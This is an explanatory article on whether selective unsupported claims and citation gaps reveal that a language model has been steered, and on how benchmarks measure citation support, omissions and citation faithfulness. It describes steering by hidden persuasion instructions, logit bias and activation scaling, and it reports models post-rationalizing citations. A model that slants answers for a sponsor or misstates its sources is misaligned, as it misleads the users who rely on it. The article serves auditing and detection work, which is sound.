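# Selective unsupported claims and citation gaps as evidence that a language model has been steered

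## What is a citation gap, and why might it point to steering?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Many now attach citations to their answers so that readers can check statements against a web page or document.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare two makers of home batteries, company A and company B. The answer lists several faults of company A, each with a link to a news report or a regulator's notice. It then says that company B's product is more reliable and its customers are more satisfied, but gives no link for either claim. A reader might well suspect that someone has arranged for the assistant to favour company B. That suspicion could be right, but the missing links could also have an ordinary explanation.

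A claim is one checkable factual statement in a model's answer, such as "Company B has the more satisfied customers", as opposed to an opinion such as "Company B is wonderful". A claim is unsupported if the answer gives no source that backs it, even if the claim is true. A citation gap is a place where a claim needs a source but the source is missing, unreachable or invented, or does not back the claim. Citation gaps are selective when they are more common on one topic, person or viewpoint than on comparable ones. Steering is any deliberate intervention, in training or deployment, that pushes a model's answers toward a chosen direction. One easy way to steer a model is to give it a hidden instruction, which is text about how to answer that the user does not see.

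### How an answer comes to have citations

A language model's knowledge from training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this store parametric memory, and it has no citations attached. A model answering from parametric memory alone can still write a reference, but it generates the author and title the same way it generates any other words, so the work may not exist.

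Most systems that cite therefore bring in outside documents. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counted 126 approaches that use external sources when answering and 25 that rely on the model's weights. The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and places them in the model's input before the model writes. RAG doesn't produce citations by itself. As Schreieder and colleagues point out, a designer has to add a mechanism that links statements to documents.

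Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes one such mechanism. The model determines whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it generates queries, processes the results and writes a reply with annotations. Each annotation marks the start and end of a stretch of text and links it to a web address. Any text outside the annotations has no linked source.

Other systems write first and look for sources afterwards. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with citing while writing, using the same small Llama model for nearly every method. On a benchmark of open-domain questions, their most elaborate method for adding citations to a finished draft included 75% of the citations it should have had. The corresponding method for citing while writing included 37%. The number of uncited claims therefore depends heavily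 on how a system adds citations, even when nobody has tried to steer the answer.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest citation gap is a claim with no source. Identifying one requires judging whether a source is needed, and models and people disagree about that. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared which sentences each would pick as needing a citation. All but one of the models picked sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "Citation needed" substantially more often than people did. Two models, Llama 70B and DeepSeek, exceeded the human rate by more than 25%. The paper's explanation is that the tag appears often in training data, which influences the models' choices.

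A claim can also cite a source that does not support it. This is harder to notice than a missing citation because few readers open the link. *Citation Failure* (2025) found that models fail mainly by citing too little or citing the wrong thing, and that the balance between the two depends on the task. On two of its datasets, most failures were wrong citations. On the others, most models cited some of the evidence they should have, but not all of it.

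Other citations point to sources that nobody can find, either because the page has vanished or because the model made up the reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, calls the made-up references phantom citations.

In the fourth kind of gap, a model leaves out relevant evidence, and no single sentence reveals the omission. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. A model would state one document's answer as ordinary fact without mentioning the conflict. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found a milder version in scientific writing. When models were asked to write citation sentences, only 10.7% to 17.2% of the sentences contrasted one work with another, a lower rate than human authors had in the same context. Nobody had steered those models. An answer with this kind of gap can pass a link-by-link check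 because the check covers only the sources the answer cites.

### Where steering can enter

People can intervene at many points between a language model's training data and its output, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) catalogues most of them. Someone with influence over the training data can plant documents that praise company B. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can teach a model to describe company B favorably. So can preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that human raters or a scoring program rate highly.

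After training, a one-sentence hidden instruction can have the same effect. Whoever filters the documents a model retrieves also controls what it can cite. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for web search in Claude, explains how developers can restrict results to approved domains or block named ones. It adds that the operator's instructions can make the model more likely to search or to answer directly. These settings have many honest uses (a hospital may want only medical sources), but they also let an operator change the pattern of citations without retraining the model.

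Two further interventions happen while the model runs and add no text to its input. One alters activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it writes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that influence whether it adds a citation mark to a short factual answer. Multiplying the output of these components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly omitted and hardly changed the answers. Multiplying the output of a related set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there. The paper's aim was to correct citation errors, but in a model like this one, an operator with access to the internals could probably use the same method to reduce the number of citations while leaving the claims almost unchanged.

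The other run-time intervention alters token probabilities. At each step a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and converts the scores into probabilities. Camargo writes the intervention as

z′ = z + λs

where s is a bonus or penalty for the token and λ sets its strength. The effect is to multiply the token's probability by e^(λs) and then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. If "company B" had a 20% chance of coming next and receives a bonus of λs = 1, its chance rises to about 40%. Every rival remains possible, so there is no forbidden word for a tester to stumble on. Camargo presents this as a demonstration of what is feasible and offers no evidence that any major provider does it.

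### Why a pushed claim should lose its sources

Steering a model changes what it writes but not the sources available to it. If a model that normally cites sources is steered to make a claim about company B that no available source supports, it can state the claim without a citation, cite a source that doesn't support it, or invent a source. Each of these is a citation gap. The gaps should cluster around company B, while complaints about company A, which real reports support, should keep their citations. This is the strongest argument for treating a selective gap as a sign of steering. It requires no theory of motives, only a mismatch between the claim the model is steered to make and the available sources.

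An experiment on book recommendations comes closest to showing the effect directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most of them with the help of a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these had no better record than the others. In one condition, a hidden instruction told the model to persuade people to take the sponsored books. Its descriptions of those books contained "embellishment" 43 percentage points more often than its descriptions of the rest. Embellishment here means plausible praise of a book's reception or cultural importance, stated as fact, that cannot be verified from the catalogue data. Praise that the catalogue showed to be false appeared only 3 points more often for sponsored books. When the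 chatbot listed the sponsored books first but had no instruction to persuade, it described the two groups in nearly indistinguishable language.

This selective pattern of unsupported claims has a known cause and looks much like the battery example. The match is imperfect because the catalogue is a narrow standard for checking claims. Some of the embellishments may have been true, and a model with web access might have found a review to cite for them.

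In a related study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. When told to argue with facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model told to produce many supporting facts may run short of true ones. The study measured accuracy, not citations, though a false claim is presumably hard to source well. By contrast, fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations did not make them more persuasive, and their claims became about 5 points more accurate.

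The argument applies only when the sources do not back the claim, and a good deal of steering needs no such claims. Camargo gives the example of a question about regulation, where one answer dwells on consumer protection and another on compliance costs, and both are factually defensible. Steering a model from one to the other requires no fabrication. In the book experiment, the tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were caveats about the rival books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them, and Salvi and colleagues compare the result to "selective neglect". A steered assistant could cite company A's recalls and company B's genuine awards but omit company B's recalls, and every citation would still be accurate. An answer with no uncited claims is therefore poor evidence that nobody has steered the model.

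### From a gap to an intention

Getting from the battery answer to an accusation takes five steps, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the next.

1. A gap exists.
2. The gap is selective.
3. Ordinary causes do not explain it.
4. A particular intervention caused it.
5. Someone intended it.

A checker with a fixed rule for what counts as support can establish from a single answer that a citation gap exists. Selectivity is a difference between rates, so showing that the gap is selective requires many answers about company B and many about firms of similar size, age and press coverage, all in reply to questions with the same wording.

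The argument for steering in the battery example is most likely to fail because the citation gap could have an ordinary cause. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. If company A's faults were reported last month and company B's good reputation is decades old, an assistant built this way may look up the faults and recall the reputation, which would produce the same pattern of links as in the example. The cause could also be more unusual. Van Dort and Heuss found that the decision to cite depended heavily on whether names in the question matched names in the document, in a process partly separate from the one that produced the answer. A report that refers to company B only by its parent company's name might therefore inform the answer without being cited.

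Ruling all this out would leave a difference whose source is still unknown. The same difference could come from fine-tuning, a hidden instruction or a filtered search, and Camargo argues that detecting a shift in behaviour does not identify the layer responsible for it. Identifying the intervention requires evidence beyond the answers, such as the instruction itself or access to the system's configuration.

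Even a proven intervention may not have been meant to slant the model's answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* warns that an instruction to return only JSON-formatted data can leave a response with few or no citations. An operator who used that hidden instruction for one product line but not another could create a selective gap without intending any slant. Training can also have effects that no one planned. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) uses the phrase "hidden intentions" for manipulative patterns in a model's output, whether they emerge unplanned from preference training or are planted through poisoned data or covert fine-tuning, so the phrase does not imply that any person intended them.

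*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a dispute of this kind, in which users complained that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, in a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, while the paper argues that a commercial motive is technically hard to rule out. The transcripts are consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them would require evidence about people, such as a contract, an internal message, or a record of who approved a change and why.

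## How is support for a claim measured?

A source supports a claim, in the sense that researchers measure, if someone who read the source would find the claim in it. Turning that idea into a score takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Decide which claims need a source.
3. Fetch the text of the cited sources.
4. Judge whether that text supports each claim.
5. Combine the judgments into a score.

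In the early studies, people did most of this by hand, but software built on language models now does nearly all of it. Some of the choices made in these steps can hide a gap like the one in the battery example, or make one appear where none exists.

### Turning an answer into a list of claims

The simplest unit for measuring support is the sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people check, sentence by sentence, the citations of four search engines that write their own answers. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) also split most answers into sentences. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), checks citations with software instead of people.

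Sentences are easy to identify, but one sentence can contain several claims. If a sentence states four facts and its sources cover three, a sentence-level check marks the whole sentence as unsupported. Newer benchmarks therefore use a language model to extract individual claims. This gives a finer count, but the list of claims depends on which model is used.

Each claim also has to make sense out of context. Nobody can check "It has the better safety record" without knowing what "it" is and what it is being compared with. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement a standalone proposition if a reader can interpret it knowing only when it was made. In the paper's example, a chatbot replies "he was 25 years old", which in that conversation means that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.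 A checker has to test the longer statement.

Measuring support also requires deciding which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". They excluded little besides the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. Gao and colleagues likewise treated almost every sentence as needing a citation.

A looser rule would require the checker to decide which claims are obvious. If company B's good reputation seems obvious, the checker won't count unsourced praise of it, and the citation gap between the two companies will disappear. People and models already disagree about which sentences need a citation, so a rule that leaves little to judgment is safer for comparing two companies, even if it counts some trivial claims.

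### Getting the source text

ALCE uses a closed collection of documents, cut into 100-word passages, so the cited text is always available. Checking answers from the open web is harder. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), which downloads each cited web page and passes its text to a language model.

Downloading a cited page fails when the link is dead or the site blocks automated requests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 5% to 18% of cited addresses did not open, depending on the system. In one of the paper's datasets, sites refused automated requests for a further 7% to 17% of addresses. Most of those sites belonged to academic publishers, and nearly all the refused pages opened in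 a real browser. A checker that scores a blocked page as "no support" will therefore make topics that rely on journal articles look badly sourced.

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids the problem by having the system under test supply excerpts from its own sources. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system can earn half credit by providing only a source's title. Because the system picks the excerpts, the judge will not see the source's next paragraph, even if it retracts what the excerpt says.

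### What counts as support

Most later work builds on the standard that Rashkin and colleagues set out, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Write *s* for a standalone proposition and *P* for the passages that a system provides with it. The proposition meets the standard if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to this sentence:

"According to *P*, *s*."

The system has to provide *P*, so a true claim with no citation fails.

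The test allows some reasoning. One of the paper's examples gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. No passage contains that number, so a reader has to add up the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the times refer to the theatrical versions. Careful people can disagree about how much of this a source may leave to the reader, so even perfect judges would sometimes disagree about support.

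AIS measures whether the cited source supports a claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the claim is true, and they leave the source's quality to other measures. If an assistant says that company B has the most satisfied customers and cites company B's own brochure saying so, the claim passes. A steered model could therefore get a perfect score by citing sources like this.

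ALCE automates the test with a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first entails the second and 0 otherwise. FACT and ScholarQA-CS2 both use a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead.

### Citation recall

Liu and colleagues defined the two measures that most benchmarks still use, and Gao and colleagues wrote them in a form that a computer can apply. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. For an answer with *n* claims,

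recall = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

where rᵢ is 1 if claim *i* has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail the claim. Otherwise rᵢ is 0. A claim with no citation scores 0 and stays in the denominator.

An invented answer about the two battery makers contains ten claims, six about company A and four about company B. All six claims about company A have a citation, as do two of the claims about company B. The sources fully support seven of the eight cited claims, and the exception is about company A. Citation recall is therefore 7/10, or 70%.

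Now suppose a checker looks only at claims that have a citation. The score is 7/8, or 88%, because the two bare claims about company B never enter the calculation. Splitting the answer by company shows how misleading this can be:

| | Claims | Cited | Fully supported | Recall | Cited claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| Company B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
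| Whole answer | 10 | 8 | 7 | 70% | 88% |

Company B's claims have much weaker support than company A's when measured by recall, but they get a perfect cited-only score. An auditor who relied on the cited-only score would conclude that the assistant is more careful about company B than about company A.

FACT's main score has this blind spot. Its judge extracts pairs, each made of a statement and the web address cited for it, and removes duplicates. For one task the formula is

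citation accuracy = supported pairs / all pairs

and the benchmark averages this over its tasks. A report with no citations at all scores 0, but a report with fifty claims and one good citation scores 100%. Du and colleagues also count "effective citations", the average number of supported pairs per task. A low count is a warning sign, but it could mean either a short report or a long one full of bare claims.

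### Citation precision, and how its definition changed

Recall is easy to inflate. Liu and colleagues point out that a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet for every statement. Such a system would have low citation precision, which is the share of citations that support their claim. Precision is harder to score when a source supports only part of a claim.

Liu and colleagues had people label each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and calculated

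precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

where N is the number of citations and T_fs is the number that fully support their claim. T_ps counts partial supporters, but only where the sources together support the whole claim and none of them does so alone. This protects a system that combines evidence. If one page says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and another that it lowers cholesterol, both deserve credit for a sentence that says it does both.

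ALCE replaced the three labels with a test of whether a citation is removable. It calls a citation irrelevant if the source cannot support the claim by itself and the other cited sources can support it together. A citation receives credit only if its claim is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. Redundant sources all receive credit if each would be enough alone, since human writers often cite several. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method overlooks partial support.

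ScholarQA-CS2 uses a looser standard for precision, where full or partial support is enough, but recall still requires full support. It calculates precision for each claim and then averages over claims.

Changing one detail of the invented answer shows how much the definition matters. The answer now has ten citations, three of which are for one of its seven supported claims, "Company A recalled two models in March after fires in three homes". A regulator's notice confirms the two models and the month. A newspaper links the recall to fires in three homes but doesn't name the models or give the date. A blog post mentions only that there was a recall. The other six supported claims each have one source that fully supports them. The failed claim is that company A settled a lawsuit for $4 million, and its source confirms the settlement but gives no sum.

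| Rule | When a citation counts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | It fully supports the claim, or it supports part of a claim that the sources fully support only in combination | 9/10 |
| ALCE | The sources together fully support the claim, and this one is either sufficient alone or necessary to the rest | 8/10 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | It supports all or part of the claim | 10/10 |
| FACT | It supports the claim sufficiently by itself | 6/10 |

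The answer, its sources and the recall score (70%) are the same in every row. Under ALCE, the blog post fails because the other two sources are enough, and the source for the settlement fails because the claim as a whole is unsupported. FACT scores each pair separately, so none of the three sources for the claim about the recall passes (assuming its judge treats partial evidence as insufficient).

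Scores for real outputs also depend on the scoring rules. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored several models under both ALCE's rules and its own revised ones. In one setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 39.5% under ALCE and 72.3% under the revision, while its recall changed little, from 23.7% to 26.1%. Llama 2 7B's precision was 61.6% under ALCE and 70.3% under the revision, so it led GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 22 points under ALCE but trailed it by 2 points under the revision.

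Citation recall is more useful than citation precision for measuring a selective gap, because it counts claims that have no citation and its definition has been fairly stable. Precision helps distinguish a claim that has no source from one whose source doesn't support it.

### How well do current systems score?

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four search engines and found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall) and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people found more useful tended to have less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because sentences copied from a web page match their source well but may not answer the question.

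Researchers have since turned to deep research systems, which search in many rounds and write long reports with dozens of citations. DeepResearch Bench gives these systems 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. In reports that Du and colleagues collected in spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 81% with 111 effective citations per task. OpenAI Deep Research had 78% with 41, and Perplexity Deep Research had 90% with 31. GPT-4o Search Preview, an ordinary model with web search, had 88% with fewer than 5. These figures don't measure how many claims in each report had no citation. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026).

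ScholarQA-CS2 does count bare claims. Its test set has 100 computer-science questions based on real users' queries, and it is part of AstaBench, a suite of 11 benchmarks for research assistants (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025). AstaBench provides a shared set of search tools over one collection of papers, with a cut-off date of May 2025 for these questions. Bragg and colleagues added the tools because a system can win a comparison just by having access to better documents. Sharing search tools would also help anyone looking for steering, since it removes one ordinary reason for two systems to cite differently.

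Companies' own products do not always run in that controlled setting, but researchers have scored the reports these products write with the same measures. The figures below come from a comparison in *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Coverage is the share of expected points that a report includes.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
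| DeepRubric-8B | 91.5% | 72.2% | 86.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8% | 45.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5% | 29.4% | 83.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3% | 37.6% | 91.6% |

None of the commercial systems in the table fully supported half of its claims, though most covered more than 90% of the expected points. OpenAI Deep Research resembles the invented example, since most of its citations are sound but most of its claims lack full support. These are not the newest models, and half credit for title-only sources may have lowered some of the scores. The top system also comes from the institute that built the benchmark. Even so, low recall is evidently common in products that nobody suspects of favouring one computer-science method over another.

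Training also affects recall. Zhu and colleagues built DeepRubric-8B, a small model, on Qwen3-8B. During reinforcement learning, a fifth of its reward depended on citation quality and another fifth on format. Qwen3-8B with search but without this training had a recall of 40.3%. A model's overall recall may therefore reflect what its developers rewarded more than any slant in its answers.

Perplexity's benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), has 100 tasks in 10 domains, drawn from requests that people made to Perplexity Deep Research. It grades reports against task-specific criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation quality. Perplexity Deep Research came first in every domain and category. Steel.dev's leaderboard, which reproduces scores from the paper, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 46.7% and an OpenAI Deep Research system at 41.9%. The overall score is a weak measure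 of uncited claims, because good analysis can make up for poor citation. The ranking also warrants some caution, because Perplexity's product won on tasks taken from its own users.

*DREAM* (2026), which tested three open-source research agents, reports the largest gap between content and citation scores. One agent, Smolagents Open Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76 out of 100 for covering key information but less than 5 for "citation integrity". Another, Tongyi Deep Research, scored about 1 on citation integrity. The paper attributes these low scores to both agents rarely attaching their claims to particular sources. Someone who saw only one paragraph from such an agent might find its lack of sources suspicious, but the rest of the report would look the same.

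Comparing scores across benchmarks is risky. Perplexity Deep Research had 90% citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench and 47% citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2, but the two benchmarks differ in their questions, dates, rules for partial support and how the judge gets the source text. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark, warns that such comparisons must allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) shows that the same query can return different sources each time, so scores from a single run also have a margin of error.

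### How often is the judge wrong?

Automatic judges make mistakes, and estimates of how many vary widely. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate when judging answers from Microsoft's New Bing. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and the paper cautions that a model may be biased when it judges its own text. *AttributionBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic judges, tested GPT-4, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a range of open models, and concluded that automatic evaluation of attribution was "still very challenging".

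Du and colleagues reported better results for FACT. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with 96% of the human "supported" labels and 92% of the human "unsupported" labels. The sample is small, and the task was easier than a full check because every pair already had a citation and a page to read.

The results were less encouraging in the 2026 study of ScholarQA-CS2, in which Hwang and colleagues had five experts rate reports on the same measures as the judge. The experts picked five to eight central claims in each report and checked their citations. The researchers then compared pairs of reports to see whether the experts and the judge agreed on which report did better, or that the two tied. On questions near the experts' own field, agreement was 63% for citation recall and 50% for precision.

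Part of the disagreement came from the first step of the procedure, because the experts and the judge had often checked different claims. When Hwang and colleagues had both check the same claims in a follow-up, agreement rose to 69% for recall and 75% for precision. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts. Much of the remaining disagreement came from reports by one product, Elicit, and without them agreement was 75% for recall and 81% for precision.

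Judge error does not explain all of this disagreement. When experts evaluated answers to questions they had written, on subjects they knew well, their agreement with the judge on citation recall fell from 63% to 53%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that deeper knowledge gives people more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs. The experts also disagreed with each other about which of two reports they preferred, with pairs agreeing only 55% of the time under a strict treatment of ties.

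Judge errors that are equally common on two topics shrink a selective gap in support between them but do not create one. Suppose that every claim has a citation, and that sources support 90% of the claims on one topic and 60% on the other. A judge with FACT's error rates would accept 96% of the supported claims and 8% of the unsupported ones. Measured support would be about 87% and 61%, so a true gap of 30 points would appear as 26.

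Errors that differ between topics are more dangerous. Suppose true support is 80% on both topics, but the judge wrongly accepts 8% of the unsupported claims about company A and 40% of those about company B. This could happen if company B's sources were long technical documents that the judge handled poorly. The reported figures would be 78% and 85%, and the gap, about 6 points before rounding, would come entirely from the judge. An overall accuracy figure cannot rule this out. People would have to label a sample of claims about each company and compare the judge's error rates.

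Using a judge from a different developer than the system under test is a sensible precaution, especially since FACT and ScholarQA-CS2 both rely on a Gemini model and have scored Google's products. When Hwang and colleagues rescored the same reports with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the overall scores from different judges correlated at between 0.73 and 0.92. This agreement supports the general ranking of reports, but the judges could still miss the same problems with claims about a particular company or viewpoint.

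### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Citation recall and citation precision don't measure omissions, and leaving claims out can even raise a score. Deleting the invented answer's three claims that lack full support would raise its recall from 70% to 100%.

Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case of this. They used the first two sentences of the best-matching passage as the answer and cited that passage. The citation scores were almost perfect. The weakness of these answers showed up in a separate measure of correctness, which compared each answer with a list of things that a good answer should contain.

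Measuring omission always requires a list of that kind, drawn up independently of the answer. The calculation is simple:

coverage = listed items that the answer includes / all listed items

Suppose a regulator's database shows five recalls each for battery makers A and B, and the assistant mentions four of A's and none of B's. Coverage is 80% for A and 0% for B, regardless of the citation scores.

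Benchmarks build their lists in different ways. ScholarQA-CS2 has language models propose the key points that a good report should include, merges the proposals, and then has a judge check each report against them. *Dr. Bench* (2025) supplies trustworthy source links for each task and gives more weight to an exact citation of a listed source than to a general mention. *DR³-Eval* (2026) extracts points specific to each source document and checks whether the report includes them. The last two designs are better suited to investigating steering, because a report can include a point without citing the evidence for it.

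The list can itself be slanted. If a language model writes it from memory and shares the tested model's preference for company B, company B's recalls may be missing from both the list and the tested model's answer. Building the list from documents reduces this risk. Zhu and colleagues compared grading criteria built from retrieved evidence with criteria that a model wrote after seeing the question and some search results. They took 750 reports, changed three to five facts in each, and checked whether the criteria scored the original higher than the altered copy. The evidence-based criteria failed to score the original higher in 6% of the pairs, compared with 13% for the other criteria. The test covered false statements rather than missing ones, but it suggests that criteria tied to specific evidence are better at detecting errors.

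Judging coverage is no easier than judging citations. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge and the experts agreed in only 58% to 60% of comparisons on which of two reports covered more of the expected answer.

The auditor's list should also consist of specific facts, such as company B's recalls, rather than relevant pages, because systems often leave relevant pages uncited. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 43% of web pages on the right topic received no citation. The researchers then examined 949 pairs in which a system had retrieved two pages for a query and cited only one. In 66% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked information that the query called for; for example, it covered British tax deadlines when the question was about American ones. In another 24%, the system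 could not properly load or read the page. An auditor who counted every uncited page as an omission would therefore include many pages that didn't answer the query or that the system couldn't read. For each fact on the list, the auditor should confirm that the system could open and read a document that states it.

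## Did the model use the source it cites?

Citation recall and citation precision compare an answer with the text of its sources, but they don't show where the answer came from. If an assistant states that company B won a safety award and links to the award page, the citation counts as correct whether the model learned of the award from that page, knew about it from training, or was instructed to mention it in a hidden prompt.

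Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named the missing property citation faithfulness. A citation of a document for a statement is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

Citation scores test the second condition. The third is much harder to check, as an example from the paper shows. A model has two documents and the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. The citation is faithful if the answer came from document 1, but it is a post-rationalization if the answer came from training and the model then attached a document that agreed. The answer looks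 the same in both cases, so a reader could spot a problem only if the model cited document 2, which mentions Berlin but not that it is the capital.

Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from parametric memory should either cite itself or omit the citation. By this standard, a claim with no citation can be honest, since a model that omitted the citation in these cases would leave a gap wherever it relied on memory. Attaching a plausible link to every claim would raise the model's citation recall but misreport where its claims came from.

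System design involves the same trade-off. Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if a system searches for them after writing the answer, because that search played no part in the writing. But when Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches, adding citations to a finished draft produced about twice as many of the expected citations as citing while writing.

### The planting experiment

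Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real users' queries, with five Wikipedia passages for each question, and it wrote answers with citations. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore it.

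Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was relevant but uncited in the first answer, in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was a random passage. The analysis focused on the 63% to 70% of new answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents the 57% as a finding about current RAG systems in general, but the figure comes from one model, one dataset and the placement with the highest rate. The experiment also had no control, so it could not show how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted phrase.

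In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control and smaller, open models. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The other three, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, are search agents that other groups trained from that baseline, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. All four models answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets, using five retrieved passages and giving exactly one citation per sentence. The researchers then took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage.

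In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The baseline named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

The researchers measured how much of this behaviour the planted words caused:

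attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is zero by construction. Taking the four words out restores the original input, and the models ran without random sampling, so they would repeat their original answers, which had not cited those passages for those sentences. On Natural Questions, the baseline cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences, or 14.0%. These are the attributable rates for all four models:

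| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The baseline's 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, including 10.4% to 17.8% on Natural Questions and 1.8% to 3.9% on RAGTruth. With the same prompt and no steering, the baseline was about five times as likely to follow the planted words on HAGRID as on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses general web text and produces longer answers, while the other three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences explains the lower rate on RAGTruth.

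Reinforcement learning brought no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the baseline on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but it could have missed a smaller benefit. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the lack of improvement to rewards that did not depend on citations, so an agent that gave the right answer but cited the wrong passage was not penalized.

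The setting was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches over several rounds but here had to answer from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline. The study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of that training.

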